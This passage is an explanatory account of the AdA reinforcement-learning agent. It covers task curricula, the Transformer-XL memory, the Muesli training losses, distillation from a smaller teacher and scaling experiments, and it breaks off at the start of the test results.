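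### Prioritised level replay

Prioritised level replay, or PLR, adapts a method that Minqi Jiang and colleagues published in 2021. It keeps an archive of up to 1,000 tasks, each with a fitness score that estimates how much the agent still has to gain from it. Once the archive holds at least 900 tasks, the training program repeats these steps:

1. With probability 0.2, it draws a task from the archive and trains the agent on it for 30 trials. Tasks with high fitness are more likely to come up, as are tasks that it has not drawn for a long time.
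2. Otherwise, it draws a new task from the pool and runs the agent on it to measure the fitness, without training on the result.
3. If the new task's fitness is higher than the lowest in the archive, it adds the task. If the archive is then over its limit, it drops the task with the lowest fitness.

Old scores become unreliable as the agent changes, so the program also returns to tasks it has not used recently. A task can stay in the archive indefinitely if its fitness remains high.

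Ideally, fitness would measure regret, the difference between the best possible reward and what the agent actually gets. Nobody knows the best possible reward for a new task, so PLR uses the agent's prediction errors instead. At each step the network estimates the value v of its situation. One step later it has received a reward r and has a new estimate v′. The error is

| r + γv′ − v |

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 for AdA. Suppose the agent is in its last trial and estimates a value of 10. If everything goes as predicted, it might receive no reward yet and raise its estimate to 10.1. The error is then |0.99 × 10.1 − 10|, or 0.001. But if the objects it is bringing together unexpectedly vanish and the estimate falls to 0, the error is 10.

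Errors are small on tasks the agent has mastered, because it can predict what will happen, and on tasks where it never earns a reward, because it learns to expect none. They tend to be largest on tasks it solves only some of the time. Bauer and colleagues point out that errors also tend to grow as the agent earns more reward, which makes them an imperfect measure. They tried two alternatives based on the network's predictions about future steps. One did worse, and the other matched the simple error after several trials but was weaker on the first trial.

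PLR counts only the errors in the last trial of an episode. In early trials, even an agent that explores as well as possible will often make errors. Large errors in the last trial are more likely to mean that it has failed to work the task out. With three trials in the three-sphere room, an agent that has mastered the task knows by the last trial which sphere to choose, so its errors are small and the task drops out of the archive. The team found that last-trial errors worked better than first-trial errors or the average over all trials.

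Two adjustments make the scores comparable. The program averages the errors over the steps of the trial, so that long trials do not score higher just for being long. It then subtracts the running average μ for last trials with the same position in the episode, and divides by their standard deviation σ, a measure of how much they vary:

fitness = (average error − μ) / σ

Without this normalization, one-trial episodes would be chosen too often, because their last trial is also their first, and errors are usually larger in first trials. Suppose errors in one-trial episodes average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and errors in the sixth trial of six-trial episodes average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05. An error of 0.35 in a one-trial episode then gives a fitness of 0.5, while an error of 0.25 in a sixth trial gives a fitness of 2, so the six-trial task ranks higher despite its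 smaller error.

### Comparison with uniform sampling

For comparison, Bauer and colleagues also trained an agent on tasks drawn uniformly from the pool. Agents trained with either curriculum had much higher median scores on new tasks, both on the first trial and after several. PLR did better than no-op filtering, and its lead was larger when agents had more trials. This may be because PLR selects tasks by last-trial performance, which could favour tasks where learning across trials helps, but the two methods also differ in other ways, such as whether the agent can return to a task later.

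The team trained one agent per condition. In a separate check with five agents that differed only in their random starting weights, the median score had a standard deviation of at most 0.04, well below the differences between curricula.

Curricula cost extra computation, since the agent has to attempt tasks that it may never train on. No-op filtering runs the agent ten times on each candidate, while PLR runs it once. The team therefore compared the methods in two ways:

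| Measured by | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Training steps | Both curricula learn faster than uniform sampling, with PLR ahead early in training |
| Total computation | Both still learn faster; no-op filtering has a slight lead at first, and PLR overtakes it later |

Bauer and colleagues suggest that no-op filtering leads early because it runs each candidate task ten times and so selects better tasks at the start. They used PLR for the main versions of AdA and no-op filtering for most of their experiments on size.

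When the team tracked features such as the number of rules in the selected tasks, the averages started low and rose during training, even though neither curriculum measures how difficult a task is. As the agent masters tasks with few rules, they become too easy for the no-op filter or too predictable for PLR, and harder tasks replace them. Under uniform sampling, the mix of tasks would stay the same throughout.

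This kind of progression requires a pool of tasks that includes some only slightly harder than those the agent can already do. Stooke and colleagues had looked for this property in the original XLand. They changed nine-by-nine worlds a little at a time, up to 30 times, and found that small changes in layout had only a limited effect on how hard the worlds were to navigate. Changes to production rules are less gradual in one respect, because they can reverse which action is right. Exchanging A and C in Wrong Pair Disappears does this while leaving the difficulty about the same. An agent can't master both versions by memorising a solution, so the curriculum continues to include tasks that the agent has to investigate.

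### What "held-out" means

To test AdA on problems it had not practised, the team held out 1,000 tasks from the generator that made the training tasks. They checked each test task's combination of goal and production rules against the training pool and replaced the task if they found a match. The test worlds also have layouts that do not occur in training. The team checked the goals and rules of the 58 probe tasks in the same way.

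AdA cannot simply have memorised which objects to combine in a particular test task, because it never met that task's set of rules during training. If the rules are hidden, it has to discover them during the test.

But the check only excludes exact matches. A test game can differ from a training game only in the colour of one object and still count as new. Stooke and colleagues were stricter with the validation tasks they used to steer training, excluding games and worlds that were too similar to those in the final test. They measured the distance between two goals as the fraction of possible situations in which only one of them gives a reward. For instance, holding a purple sphere and holding a yellow sphere are 1/2 apart, because exactly one goal is met in two of the four combinations of holding or not holding each sphere.

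Even a test task far from every training task would share the generator's regularities. The agent always needs at most four rules, the objects for the first of them are always present at the start, and dead ends only create distractors. Outer learning can build all of this into the weights. The training tasks set the agent's prior, which fits the test tasks because they come from the same distribution. High test scores are evidence that AdA can learn new combinations of familiar elements, but they provide little evidence about tasks with a different structure, such as one in which an object's effect changes halfway through a trial.

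The probe tasks differ somewhat more from the training tasks, because people designed them and some involve situations that the generator seldom produces. In Push, Don't Lift, hidden rules destroy any object that the agent picks up, whereas the vast majority of training tasks require lifting. The probe tasks still use the same objects, relations and kinds of rule as the training tasks. AdA never trained on them, but Bauer and colleagues used scores on them to choose the training settings for their best agent, so its results on those 58 tasks may be somewhat better than they would be on a fresh set of the same kind.

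## The agent's network, its memory and its learning algorithm

Each time AdA chooses an action, its network takes in a camera image and some other information, uses its stored activations from earlier steps, and produces probabilities for the next action. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained the network's weights and also trained it to predict several steps ahead.

### One step through the network

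At every step the network receives these inputs:

| Input | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Camera image | 72 × 96 pixels, each with three colour values |
| Goal | Six numbers: the relation, whether it is negated, and the shape and colour of both objects |
| Production rules | Up to 16 rules of 26 numbers each, with special codes for hidden parts |
| Hand | Whether the agent is holding an object, how far away the object is and how hard the agent is gripping it |
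| Previous action | Ten numbers |
| Previous reward | One number |
| Time | Trials left, time left in this trial, time until the last trial, and trial length |

An image-processing network condenses the image from 20,736 numbers to 256. Two smaller networks condense the rules to 256 numbers and the goal to 8. Another network merges everything into a single vector, which has 1,536 numbers in the single-player version of AdA. This vector goes into a transformer with six layers.

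The transformer's output feeds two small networks. One estimates the value of the situation, and the other produces the action probabilities. An action has six parts, so the second network gives a separate set of probabilities for each part, and the program draws one option from each set. The single-player AdA has 353 million weights, 169 million of them in the transformer.

AdA receives both the goal and the reward as inputs. So unlike a bandit player, it doesn't have to find out what earns reward, only how to achieve the goal. The reward input confirms whether the last step met the goal, which the camera may not show if, for example, the relevant objects are behind a wall.

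The network treats the reward as one more input number, and nothing in its design favours actions that increase it. Reward-seeking behaviour comes from training, because the training program also uses the rewards to calculate how to change the weights.

### How Transformer-XL remembers

An ordinary transformer compares every step with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the computation. As *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) explains, language model developers therefore cut long texts into segments, but the model then cannot use anything from before the current segment. Transformer-XL, the variant that AdA uses, reduces this problem by keeping activations from earlier segments. In *Transformer-XL* (2019), Dai, Yang and colleagues reported that it could learn dependencies 80% longer than recurrent networks could, and 450% longer than ordinary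 transformers could.

Each layer keeps a store of the inputs it received at earlier steps. When a new step arrives, the layer computes a query from the new input alone, but computes keys and contents from the stored inputs as well. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) gives the formulas, which in simplified notation are:

q = W_q · h_new

k, v = W_k · [h_stored, h_new], W_v · [h_stored, h_new]

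Here h stands for a layer's inputs, the square brackets join two sequences end to end, and the three W's are sets of weights.

AdA stores inputs from the last 300 steps, which is 40 seconds of experience, or one trial of the maximum length. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* nevertheless lists the memory as 1,800 steps, because each of the six layers can extend its reach:

300 steps × 6 layers = 1,800 steps

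1,800 steps ÷ 7.5 steps per second = 240 seconds, or 4 minutes

1,800 steps ÷ 300 steps per trial = 6 trials of the maximum length

Suppose two objects vanish at step 100, and the agent needs this information at step 500. At step 500, each layer can attend only as far back as step 200. But at step 300, the first layer could still attend to step 100 and copy the information into its output, which the second layer can retrieve at step 500. Each further layer can extend the reach by up to 300 steps.

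The 1,800-step horizon is theoretical because it depends on these relays. The network has to look up the information at an intermediate step, before the agent needs it, and the information has to remain recoverable after the layer averages it with everything else it attends to. An experiment with demonstrations suggests that AdA's usable memory was shorter. Bauer and colleagues let another agent control the avatar in the first trial while AdA received the observations. AdA did not learn long routes this way, and the team suspects that the demonstrations did not fit in its memory, even though each lasted only one trial, or at most 300 steps. Longer stores also improved scores, as the next section describes.

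Training works over an even shorter span. AdA trains on sequences of 80 steps, or about 11 seconds, and gradients do not pass back through stored activations. If the network fails to use something that happened a minute ago, training can directly improve how it reads the stored activations, but not how it processed the original event. That processing can improve only indirectly, because the same weights process every step.

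Transformers also tend to be unstable when trained with reinforcement learning. To reduce this instability, the team rescaled the activations before each layer rather than after it, and added gates that control how much of a signal passes through parts of the network.

### What Muesli trains the network to predict

The learning algorithm comes from *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021). Its name refers to MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to predict the consequences of its moves in board games and Atari games and used those predictions to plan.

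Muesli adds a small recurrent network, called the model, to the main one. The model starts from the transformer's output at step t. Given the actions that the agent took next, it predicts rewards, values and action probabilities for up to four steps ahead. It does not predict images. Training reduces three errors, or losses:

L_r = Σᵢ ( r̂ᵢ − r(t+i) )²

L_v = Σᵢ ( v̂ᵢ − G(t+i) )²

L_π = Σᵢ KL( π*(t+i) ‖ π̂ᵢ )

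Each sum runs from i = 0, the present step, to i = 4.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| r̂ᵢ, v̂ᵢ, π̂ᵢ | The reward, value and action probabilities that the network predicts for i steps ahead |
| r(t+i) | The reward the agent actually received at that step |
| G(t+i) | An estimate of the return from that step onwards |
| π*(t+i) | Improved action probabilities for that step, which serve as the target |
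| KL(p ‖ q) | Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over actions a |

The target G combines rewards that the agent received with value estimates for what comes later. A method called Retrace corrects it for the fact that a slightly older policy collected the data. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and large when q gives a low probability to an action that p favours. (The squared errors are a simplification. The network actually spreads its value and reward predictions over 601 bins, and Hessel and colleagues train such predictions as probabilities.)

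Nobody knows the best action probabilities, so Muesli constructs a target by adjusting the existing ones:

π*(a) = π_prior(a) · exp( clip( A(a), −c, c ) ) / z

A(a) is the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it looks than the policy's average. To estimate it, the program asks the model what would follow one step after that action:

A(a) = ( r̂(a) + γv̂(a) − v ) / σ

Here r̂(a) and v̂(a) are the predicted reward and next value, γ is the discount factor, v is the value of the present situation, and σ is the typical size of an advantage. "Clip" replaces any advantage above c with c, and any below −c with −c. Dividing by z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Hessel and colleagues set c to 1 in all their experiments.

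With invented numbers for a choice between three actions, the calculation looks like this:

| Action | Prior probability | Advantage | Clipped advantage | Multiplier | Target probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn left | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.51 |

Without clipping, the probability of turning right would rise to 0.74. Clipping matters because the advantage is only the model's estimate, which may be far too high for an action the agent has rarely tried. Hessel and colleagues proved that with c = 1, a single clipped adjustment can move at most about 46% of the total probability.

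In AdA, the prior is mostly the current policy, mixed with some of the older policy that collected the data and some of a policy that chooses actions at random. The team also kept Muesli's additional loss, which directly makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

Training the model to predict several steps ahead helps even though the target uses only one step. In Hessel and colleagues' Atari experiments, scores fell when the model was trained to predict just one step, and fell further when it was no longer trained to predict action probabilities. They think the longer predictions improve the network's internal representations. Similarly, in Alchemy, extra prediction tasks brought an agent close to the ideal observer. Bauer and colleagues did not publish a comparison between Muesli and other learning algorithms, so Muesli's contribution to AdA is unknown.

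### No search when acting

AdA does not search when it acts. The program runs the network forward once per step and draws an action from the resulting probabilities. It does not use the model to try out possible actions first. (The copy of the network that acts has weights that lag slightly behind the ones in training.)

MuZero searches a tree of possible action sequences before each move, which takes a lot of computation. Hessel and colleagues designed Muesli to work without this search, and it matched MuZero on 57 Atari games, with a median score of 1,041% of human level compared with MuZero's 1,047%. In Go on a small board, Muesli won about 75% of games against the Go program Pachi, but a comparable agent that used search did better, and Muesli improved when the team added search at test time.

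Bauer and colleagues call AdA's training "model-based" because the training program uses the model's one-step predictions to compute targets. The term does not mean that AdA plans with its model. A later section on learned optimizers discusses whether the network has learned to plan within its own activations.

### Why training rewards early exploration

AdA's return continues across trial boundaries, so a success in the second trial can make up for an experiment that made the first one fail. The discount factor is 0.99 per step throughout.

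Take a task with two trials of 20 seconds, or 150 steps, each. At step 50 of the first trial, the agent brings together two objects that it needs, and both vanish. It earns nothing more in that trial. In the second trial it avoids the mistake, meets the goal at step 50 and collects a reward of 1 on each of the remaining 100 steps. Counted from the failed experiment, its return is

0.99¹⁵⁰ + 0.99¹⁵¹ + … + 0.99²⁴⁹ ≈ 14

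An agent that makes the same mistake again gets 0. Outer learning therefore favours weights that make the agent remember the failure and respond to it. It also favours experimenting in the first trial if the agent would otherwise learn nothing from it.

The two events are 150 steps apart, but training uses stretches of 80 steps, and the value estimate connects them. As the network learns which histories tend to precede success, it assigns a higher value to situations in which the agent's memory contains useful evidence, so actions that lead to those situations have a positive advantage.

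Discounting weakens this incentive considerably when trials are long:

| Trial length | Steps | Weight of a reward one trial later | Weight of a reward two trials later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 75 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 20 seconds | 150 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 40 seconds | 300 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In the earlier example of a safe option and an unknown one, exploring stops being worthwhile when each trial counts for less than a third as much as the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, this happens once trials last longer than about 15 seconds. An agent that perfectly optimized AdA's training objective would then always take the safe option, however many trials it had left.

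This matters less in tasks with no safe option, because an agent that cannot yet earn anything loses little reward by experimenting. Many XLand 2.0 tasks with hidden rules start that way. But Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that AdA could have become short-sighted because its training discounted future rewards and counted the rewards of every trial rather than only the last.

### Attention compared with recurrence

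Bauer and colleagues trained three networks of 76 million weights for 50 billion steps each to test whether attention improves on the recurrent networks of earlier agents. They trained all three without a teacher network, on tasks from the 25-billion-task pool with no-op filtering. The recurrent networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a standard design.

| Network | Memory | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
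| Transformer-XL | Stored inputs from recent steps in every layer | Best scores |
| GRU with attention | A recurrent memory plus 64 stored activations, one from every eighth step | Most of Transformer-XL's performance |
| Plain GRU | A recurrent memory of fixed size | Failed to adapt |

In a plain GRU, anything learned in the first trial must persist through hundreds of memory updates before the network can use it in the second. With attention, the network can look up an earlier moment directly. The GRU with attention could look back 64 × 8 = 512 steps, further than the 300 steps that one Transformer-XL layer can reach, but it still scored lower than Transformer-XL, so the difference in scores can't be explained by direct reach alone. The GRU with attention was also slower to run than a transformer of the same size.

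As in the curriculum comparison, the team trained each network only once, but random starting weights probably don't explain the result. No-op filtering also complicates the comparison because it selects tasks to suit each agent, so a network that learned poorly also trained on different tasks. Nor does the result show that a plain GRU can't represent a good learning procedure, since training may have failed to find one, as happened with RL² on 50-armed bandits.

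More recent work suggests that the plain GRU was the problem, rather than recurrence in general. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) combines a more elaborate recurrent memory with a small amount of attention. The memory is itself a small network, whose weights change at every step as it learns to predict one representation of the input from another. At the end of each trial, the agent stores a single summary vector, and in later trials it attends to these summaries instead of every past step.

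In mazes with sparse rewards, this agent explored more systematically than transformer-based agents and outperformed them. It also succeeded more than half the time on unfamiliar types of tasks with a simulated robot arm, and needed fewer computing resources to train than the transformers. Najar and colleagues ran the competing methods with their default settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap. They also did not test the agent on anything as varied as XLand 2.0. Still, their results suggest that an agent can learn across trials without access to a detailed record of every step.

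### The cost of training

The single-player AdA trained on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, which are built for neural networks. Training took roughly five weeks, four of which were spent on AdA itself. In those four weeks it learned from 100 billion steps, or more than 40,000 per second. At 7.5 steps per second of simulated time, that is about 420 years of experience.

Most of the computation went into acting rather than learning. For a network of AdA's size, Bauer and colleagues estimate 17.6 billion arithmetic operations for each step of acting and 3.2 billion for each step of learning. Over 100 billion steps, the total is roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the teacher or the extra runs needed to evaluate candidate tasks. The team suspects acting took more computation because the chips handle single steps inefficiently, whereas the learning program processes 80 steps at once. AdA had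 not converged when they stopped training.

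## Distillation, model size, memory length and number of tasks

Bauer and colleagues spent the first of AdA's five weeks of training on a smaller network. Early in the other four weeks, AdA learned partly from that network's choices. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that the largest network did badly without this step. Including it let the team measure how an agent's learning across trials changes with network size, memory length and number of tasks.

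### Learning from a smaller teacher

The smaller network, called the teacher, has 23 million transformer weights, while the single-player AdA has 169 million. (All sizes from here on count only transformer weights.) The teacher trained by reinforcement learning alone for 25 billion steps. Unlike the 2021 XLand agent, it got no extra rewards early in training.

AdA then started from random weights. For its first 4 billion steps, or 4% of its training, it acted for itself while the teacher received the same observations. The teacher never moved the avatar. It only produced action probabilities for the situations AdA had got into, and training pulled AdA's own probabilities towards them by reducing an extra loss:

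L_dist = Σᵢ KL( π̃(t+i) ‖ π̂ᵢ )

This is Muesli's policy loss, with the teacher's action probabilities π̃(t+i) as the target for AdA's predictions π̂ᵢ up to four steps ahead. Training one network to reproduce another's action probabilities is called distillation.

Suppose the teacher gives turning left, waiting and turning right probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while AdA gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The KL divergence is about 0.63. If training moves AdA's probabilities to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.02. The teacher's probabilities give AdA a target at every step, including the many steps without reward, from which an untrained agent would otherwise learn little.

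Bauer and colleagues multiplied this loss by 4 and added it to Muesli's losses, which had weights between 1 and 3, so AdA also learned from reward from the start. The extra loss no longer applied after 4 billion steps.

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced the method and tested it on 30 tasks in 3D worlds, including mazes and laser tag. On their scale, 100 is human performance. These are scores after 10 billion frames:

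| Agent | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Small, no teacher | 39.7 |
| Large, no teacher | 51.9 |
| Large, with the small agent as a permanent teacher | 41.2 |
| Large, with the small agent's influence fading over time | 56.9 |

If a student is trained to match its teacher throughout, its performance stays close to the teacher's, which is a good reason to drop the distillation loss early.

In one of the mazes, the agent repeatedly restarts from a random position while the walls and the goal stay in place. The large agent without a teacher never learned to remember the layout. An agent with expert teachers did, even though the loss applied only to its actions, not its memory. Schmitt and colleagues explain that the student can predict an expert's next move only by remembering what it saw before the restart.

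AdA's training creates the same pressure. If two objects vanished in the first trial, a teacher that can learn across trials will tend to keep them apart in the second, and AdA can reliably match the teacher only if it remembers what happened. Distillation can therefore pass on the use of memory as well as basic skills such as picking things up. It is unknown how much of each AdA learned this way.

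### With and without the teacher

To test how much the teacher matters, Bauer and colleagues trained transformers of 23 million and 265 million weights for 22 billion steps, each with and without a 23-million-weight teacher. The agents trained half on single-player tasks and half on two-player ones. Without a teacher, the large transformer did worse than the small one, but with a teacher it did clearly better.

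This comparison leaves out the teacher's own 22 billion steps of experience. It also stops at a fixed point, so it can't show whether the large network would eventually have caught up without the teacher.

Another experiment did count the teacher's experience as part of the student's. The team trained a 23-million-weight agent for 25 billion steps, then used it to teach a new agent of the same size and design. When the two had the same total experience, the student scored much higher than the original agent did by continuing to train. The gain therefore can't come from extra experience or a larger network. A third generation, taught by the second, improved again, but by less.

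To explain why distilling a network into an identical one helps, Bauer and colleagues speculate that an agent forms bad internal representations early in training and that a student with a competent teacher avoids them. They did not examine the representations, but earlier work makes the idea plausible.

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through a dataset and corrupted the data during the first 1,000. In one version, they started with every label wrong and gradually corrected them. After the remaining 1,500 passes through intact data, the networks were almost as accurate on the training images as networks trained only on intact data, but noticeably less accurate on new images.

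Reinforcement learning also starts with misleading data, because an agent early in training has seen little of its environment and estimates values badly. Igl and colleagues therefore periodically replaced their agents with new networks trained to imitate them. This raised scores on unseen levels of several video games. In one game, Climber, scores rose on unseen levels but not on the training levels, as one would expect if the new network copies the old one's behaviour but not its flawed representations.

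But AdA's students may also have benefited from a small penalty on large weights, which the team added during distillation. A student also becomes competent sooner, so the automatic curriculum can give it harder tasks earlier.

Large networks often cause trouble in reinforcement learning, and a teacher is not the only known remedy. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that naively enlarged networks attended to irrelevant parts of the background. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) attributes the trouble to shifting training data combined with designs that transmit gradients poorly, and reports strong results from large networks after changing the designs. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*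 (2025) lists other successful changes, such as removing many of a network's weights during training. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), agents that learned without an external reward benefited from much deeper networks. In the kickstarting experiments of 2018, the large agent beat the small one even without a teacher. AdA therefore probably needed a teacher at 265 million weights because of its design and training rather than a general limit.

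### Larger networks

To measure the effect of size, Bauer and colleagues trained seven transformers of 6 to 265 million weights on the 25-billion-task pool. All had six layers, so their memories could in theory reach equally far back, and all started with the same 23-million-weight teacher. The team compared them after 75 billion steps.

The team measured each network by its last-trial score, which is the agent's reward in the final trial of an episode divided by the best reward that a reference agent obtained on the same task. The reference agent was an earlier version of AdA, trained directly on the test tasks until it stopped improving. A score of 1 therefore means matching an agent that had practised the task, and scores above 1 are possible. For each network, the team reported the median score over 1,000 test tasks and the 20th percentile, which the agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of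 them.

Larger networks scored higher. The team plotted the results on axes where a straight line means that the shortfall from a perfect score follows a power law:

1 − y ≈ C · N^(−α)

Here y is the score, N is the number of weights, and C and α are constants. Under such a law, doubling N always cuts the remaining shortfall by the same proportion. The lines were roughly straight, and steeper when agents had more trials.

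Model size should matter more when agents get more trials, because hidden rules limit what any agent can achieve on the first trial. In the three-sphere room, for example, a larger network can't raise the first-trial limit of 1/3, but it may come closer to the limits on later trials.

However, the axes may exaggerate the effect. They stretch differences between high scores, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 covers the same distance as a rise from 0 to 0.5. Because scores are higher after more trials, the same gain looks larger there.

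Model size also had a particularly strong effect on the 20th percentile. A small network may already come close to the reference agent on tasks of medium difficulty, leaving little room for improvement. There is more room on the hardest fifth of tasks, and a task with a longer chain of rules gives the agent more to discover and remember. Bauer and colleagues conclude that larger networks can adapt to a broader range of tasks.

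The evidence for a power law is thin. The team describes the range of sizes as two to three orders of magnitude, but the largest model, at 265 million weights, is about 44 times the size of the smallest, at 6 million, which is less than two orders of magnitude. The networks had not finished learning, and the shared teacher may have suited some sizes better than others. Each size had only one training run. The earlier check with five runs found little variation, but it covered only the 23-million-weight transformer.

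### The same computation instead of the same number of steps

A larger network needs more computation per step, so comparing agents after equal numbers of steps favours size. Bauer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a fixed budget of 2 × 10²⁰ operations for acting and learning together. They also tried a fixed budget of 10²⁰ operations that counted only learning. The table shows how many billions of steps each network could take:

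| Transformer weights | Acting and learning | Learning only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 million | 97 | 92 |
| 23 million | 44 | 76 |
| 42 million | 27 | 65 |
| 57 million | 23 | 58 |
| 75 million | 18 | 51 |
| 169 million | 9 | 32 |
| 265 million | 5 | 23 |

When all compute was counted, scores peaked at around 57 million parameters and fell for larger networks. Larger networks still did better when only the compute used for learning was counted, but by less than in the original comparison.

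The two results differ because, from the smallest network to the largest, the operations per step rise 37-fold for acting but only fourfold for learning. The team suspects that the steeper rise for acting comes from the chips' inefficiency at processing single steps. If so, better engineering would move the peak towards larger networks.

The full budget was also small for the largest networks. The 265-million-weight transformer trained for only 5 billion steps, 4 billion of them with a teacher less than a tenth its size. Training the single-player AdA took roughly ten times the budget. The peak at 57 million therefore describes short training runs on this hardware, and a longer run may well favour a larger network. Still, the peak means that the rising curves in the original comparison don't show that making the network larger is the best use of a given amount of computation.

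### Longer memory

For the memory experiment, the team used transformers with 23 million weights and the pool of 200 million tasks. Each layer stored its inputs from the last 100, 300, 500 or 700 steps, giving the agent a theoretical reach of 600, 1,800, 3,000 or 4,200 steps. After 25 billion steps of training, agents with longer memories scored higher, and the difference was again clearest at the 20th percentile and with more trials.

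Lengthening the memory raised scores even when the shorter memory should have been enough. Five-trial episodes last at most 1,500 steps, yet agents improved on them as the memory's total reach grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200. When each layer stores 300 steps, information from the first trial often reaches the fifth only by passing from layer to layer, whereas a layer that stores 700 can directly access more than two trials of the maximum length. Bauer and colleagues infer that the transformer can more easily use a stored record than traces of older events in later activations.

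Longer memory still helped when agents were compared at equal total computation, whereas the largest networks lost their advantage. In that comparison, the agent with the longest memory could train for only 8 billion steps, compared with 31 billion for the one with the shortest.

### More tasks and more varied worlds

Bauer and colleagues next trained transformers of 23 and 75 million weights on each of the two task pools, for 25 billion steps. Both did better with 25 billion tasks than with 200 million, and the larger transformer gained more. The team takes this as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting, which means learning features of the training tasks that don't carry over to new ones.

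Overfitting here can't mean memorising whole tasks, because neither agent came close to seeing every task in even the small pool. If every trial had lasted the minimum of 75 steps, 25 billion steps would make about 330 million trials. The program runs each selected task for at least 30 trials, so an agent could train on at most about 11 million tasks. The small pool combines 50,000 games with 4,000 worlds, which makes 200 million tasks. But an agent could meet each game up to about 220 times on average, in different worlds. In the large pool, which has 500,000 games, it could meet each one up to about 22 times.

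An agent that repeatedly plays the same game may learn to recognise it from the goal and the visible objects, and then recall the hidden rules from its weights. This would earn reward in training but be useless in a new game. A larger pool makes recall less rewarding and investigation more rewarding. Studies of language models have found a similar effect of task diversity, described in a later section. The experiment does not isolate this mechanism, because the large pool also has more than twelve times as many worlds, and practice in more worlds could help just by improving navigation.

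A further experiment varied the worlds without changing the kinds of goals, rules and objects. One group of agents trained in 4,000 worlds, and the other in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. Each group trained on 50,000 games for 23 billion steps. Scores in the varied worlds rose with network size up to 75 million weights, the largest size tested there, while scores in the empty room peaked at 42 million.

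The evidence for the fall comes from only one larger network, with 57 million weights, and the two groups also had different teachers. The teacher for the empty room came from a line of more than six generations that began in the original XLand, while the other had learned from scratch. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the worlds. The result suggests that a larger network isn't worthwhile if the tasks are too simple, even when there are many of them, but it is the weakest of the scaling results.

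### Training on more trials

A larger network, a teacher, a longer memory and a bigger task pool improved inner learning, but none of them was needed for it to appear. The 23-million-weight transformer in the comparison of memory designs learned across trials without a teacher.

The length of training episodes affected how long agents kept learning. Agents trained on episodes of one to six trials kept improving for up to about 13 trials and then stopped. In longer episodes, they faced conditions they had never trained on. For example, one of AdA's inputs is the time until the last trial begins. This time never exceeded 200 seconds in training but can start at more than 30 minutes in a 48-trial episode.

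The team therefore trained 23-million-weight agents on episodes of up to 24 trials, for 50 billion steps. Some of these agents also had a longer memory. A small recurrent network summarised recent events at every step, and the transformer stored only every fourth summary. This extended the transformer's theoretical memory from 1,800 steps to 7,200 without increasing the computation needed for attention. The recurrent network made little difference by itself.

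| Trials in training | Memory | Effect on later trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 6 | 1,800 steps | Improvement stopped after about 13 trials |
| Up to 6 | 7,200 steps | No benefit from the longer memory |
| Up to 24 | 1,800 steps | Much better scores |
| Up to 24 | 7,200 steps | Best scores |

With both changes, agents kept improving in episodes of more than 30 minutes (48 trials of the maximum 40 seconds take 32 minutes). Memory capacity helped only agents whose training rewarded using it.

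Bauer and colleagues suggest that longer episodes let agents learn better strategies for exploring and refining. Better refinement is more likely than better exploration because of the discount factor. Even with the shortest trials, a reward ten trials away counts for only about 0.05% of an immediate one, so training gives an agent almost no incentive to explore in the first trial for the sake of the twentieth. But training does give the agent practice at acting in a twentieth trial, with a long history in memory.

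The team also concludes that the agents combined evidence from many trials instead of just reacting to the previous one. The benefit of the longer memory supports this, since even the shorter memory could reach back beyond the previous trial. But this benefit doesn't show that the agents retained everything they had learned. A 32-minute episode contains 14,400 steps, twice the longer memory's theoretical reach. By the end, information from the first half could persist only through the recurrent network's summaries or through its effect on the agent's later actions.

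## What AdA did on tasks it had never seen

After training, Bauer and colleagues froze AdA's weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the generator and 58 new probe tasks they had written by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA got better with practice on most tasks and, on the single-player probe tasks, improved about as fast as people did. It failed a few tasks no matter how many times it tried.

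### How the scoring works

AdA played each task in separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials, although its training episodes never had more than six. Only the last trial of each episode was scored, so AdA could experiment in the first seven trials of an eight-trial episode without lowering its score.

Each run depends partly on chance, because AdA samples its actions from a probability distribution and starts each trial facing a random direction. The team therefore averaged 50 runs for every combination of task and number of trials. An average score of 0.5 can mean that AdA collected all the possible reward in half the runs and none in the others, or that it succeeded in every run but so slowly that it collected only half the possible reward.

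As in the scaling experiments, a score of 1 means matching a reference agent that had trained on the test tasks. Bauer and colleagues started this agent from a copy of AdA at 40 billion steps and trained it until it stopped improving, which took less than half a billion more steps. It could store solutions in its weights, whereas AdA had to find them. The researchers made a second reference agent for the probe tasks in the same way. Neither agent's score is a true maximum, and the second agent failed a probe task that people can solve.

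### Results on the generated tasks

AdA earned some reward on the first trial in 88% of the single-player test tasks. With more trials, its scores rose:

| | First trial | 13th trial |
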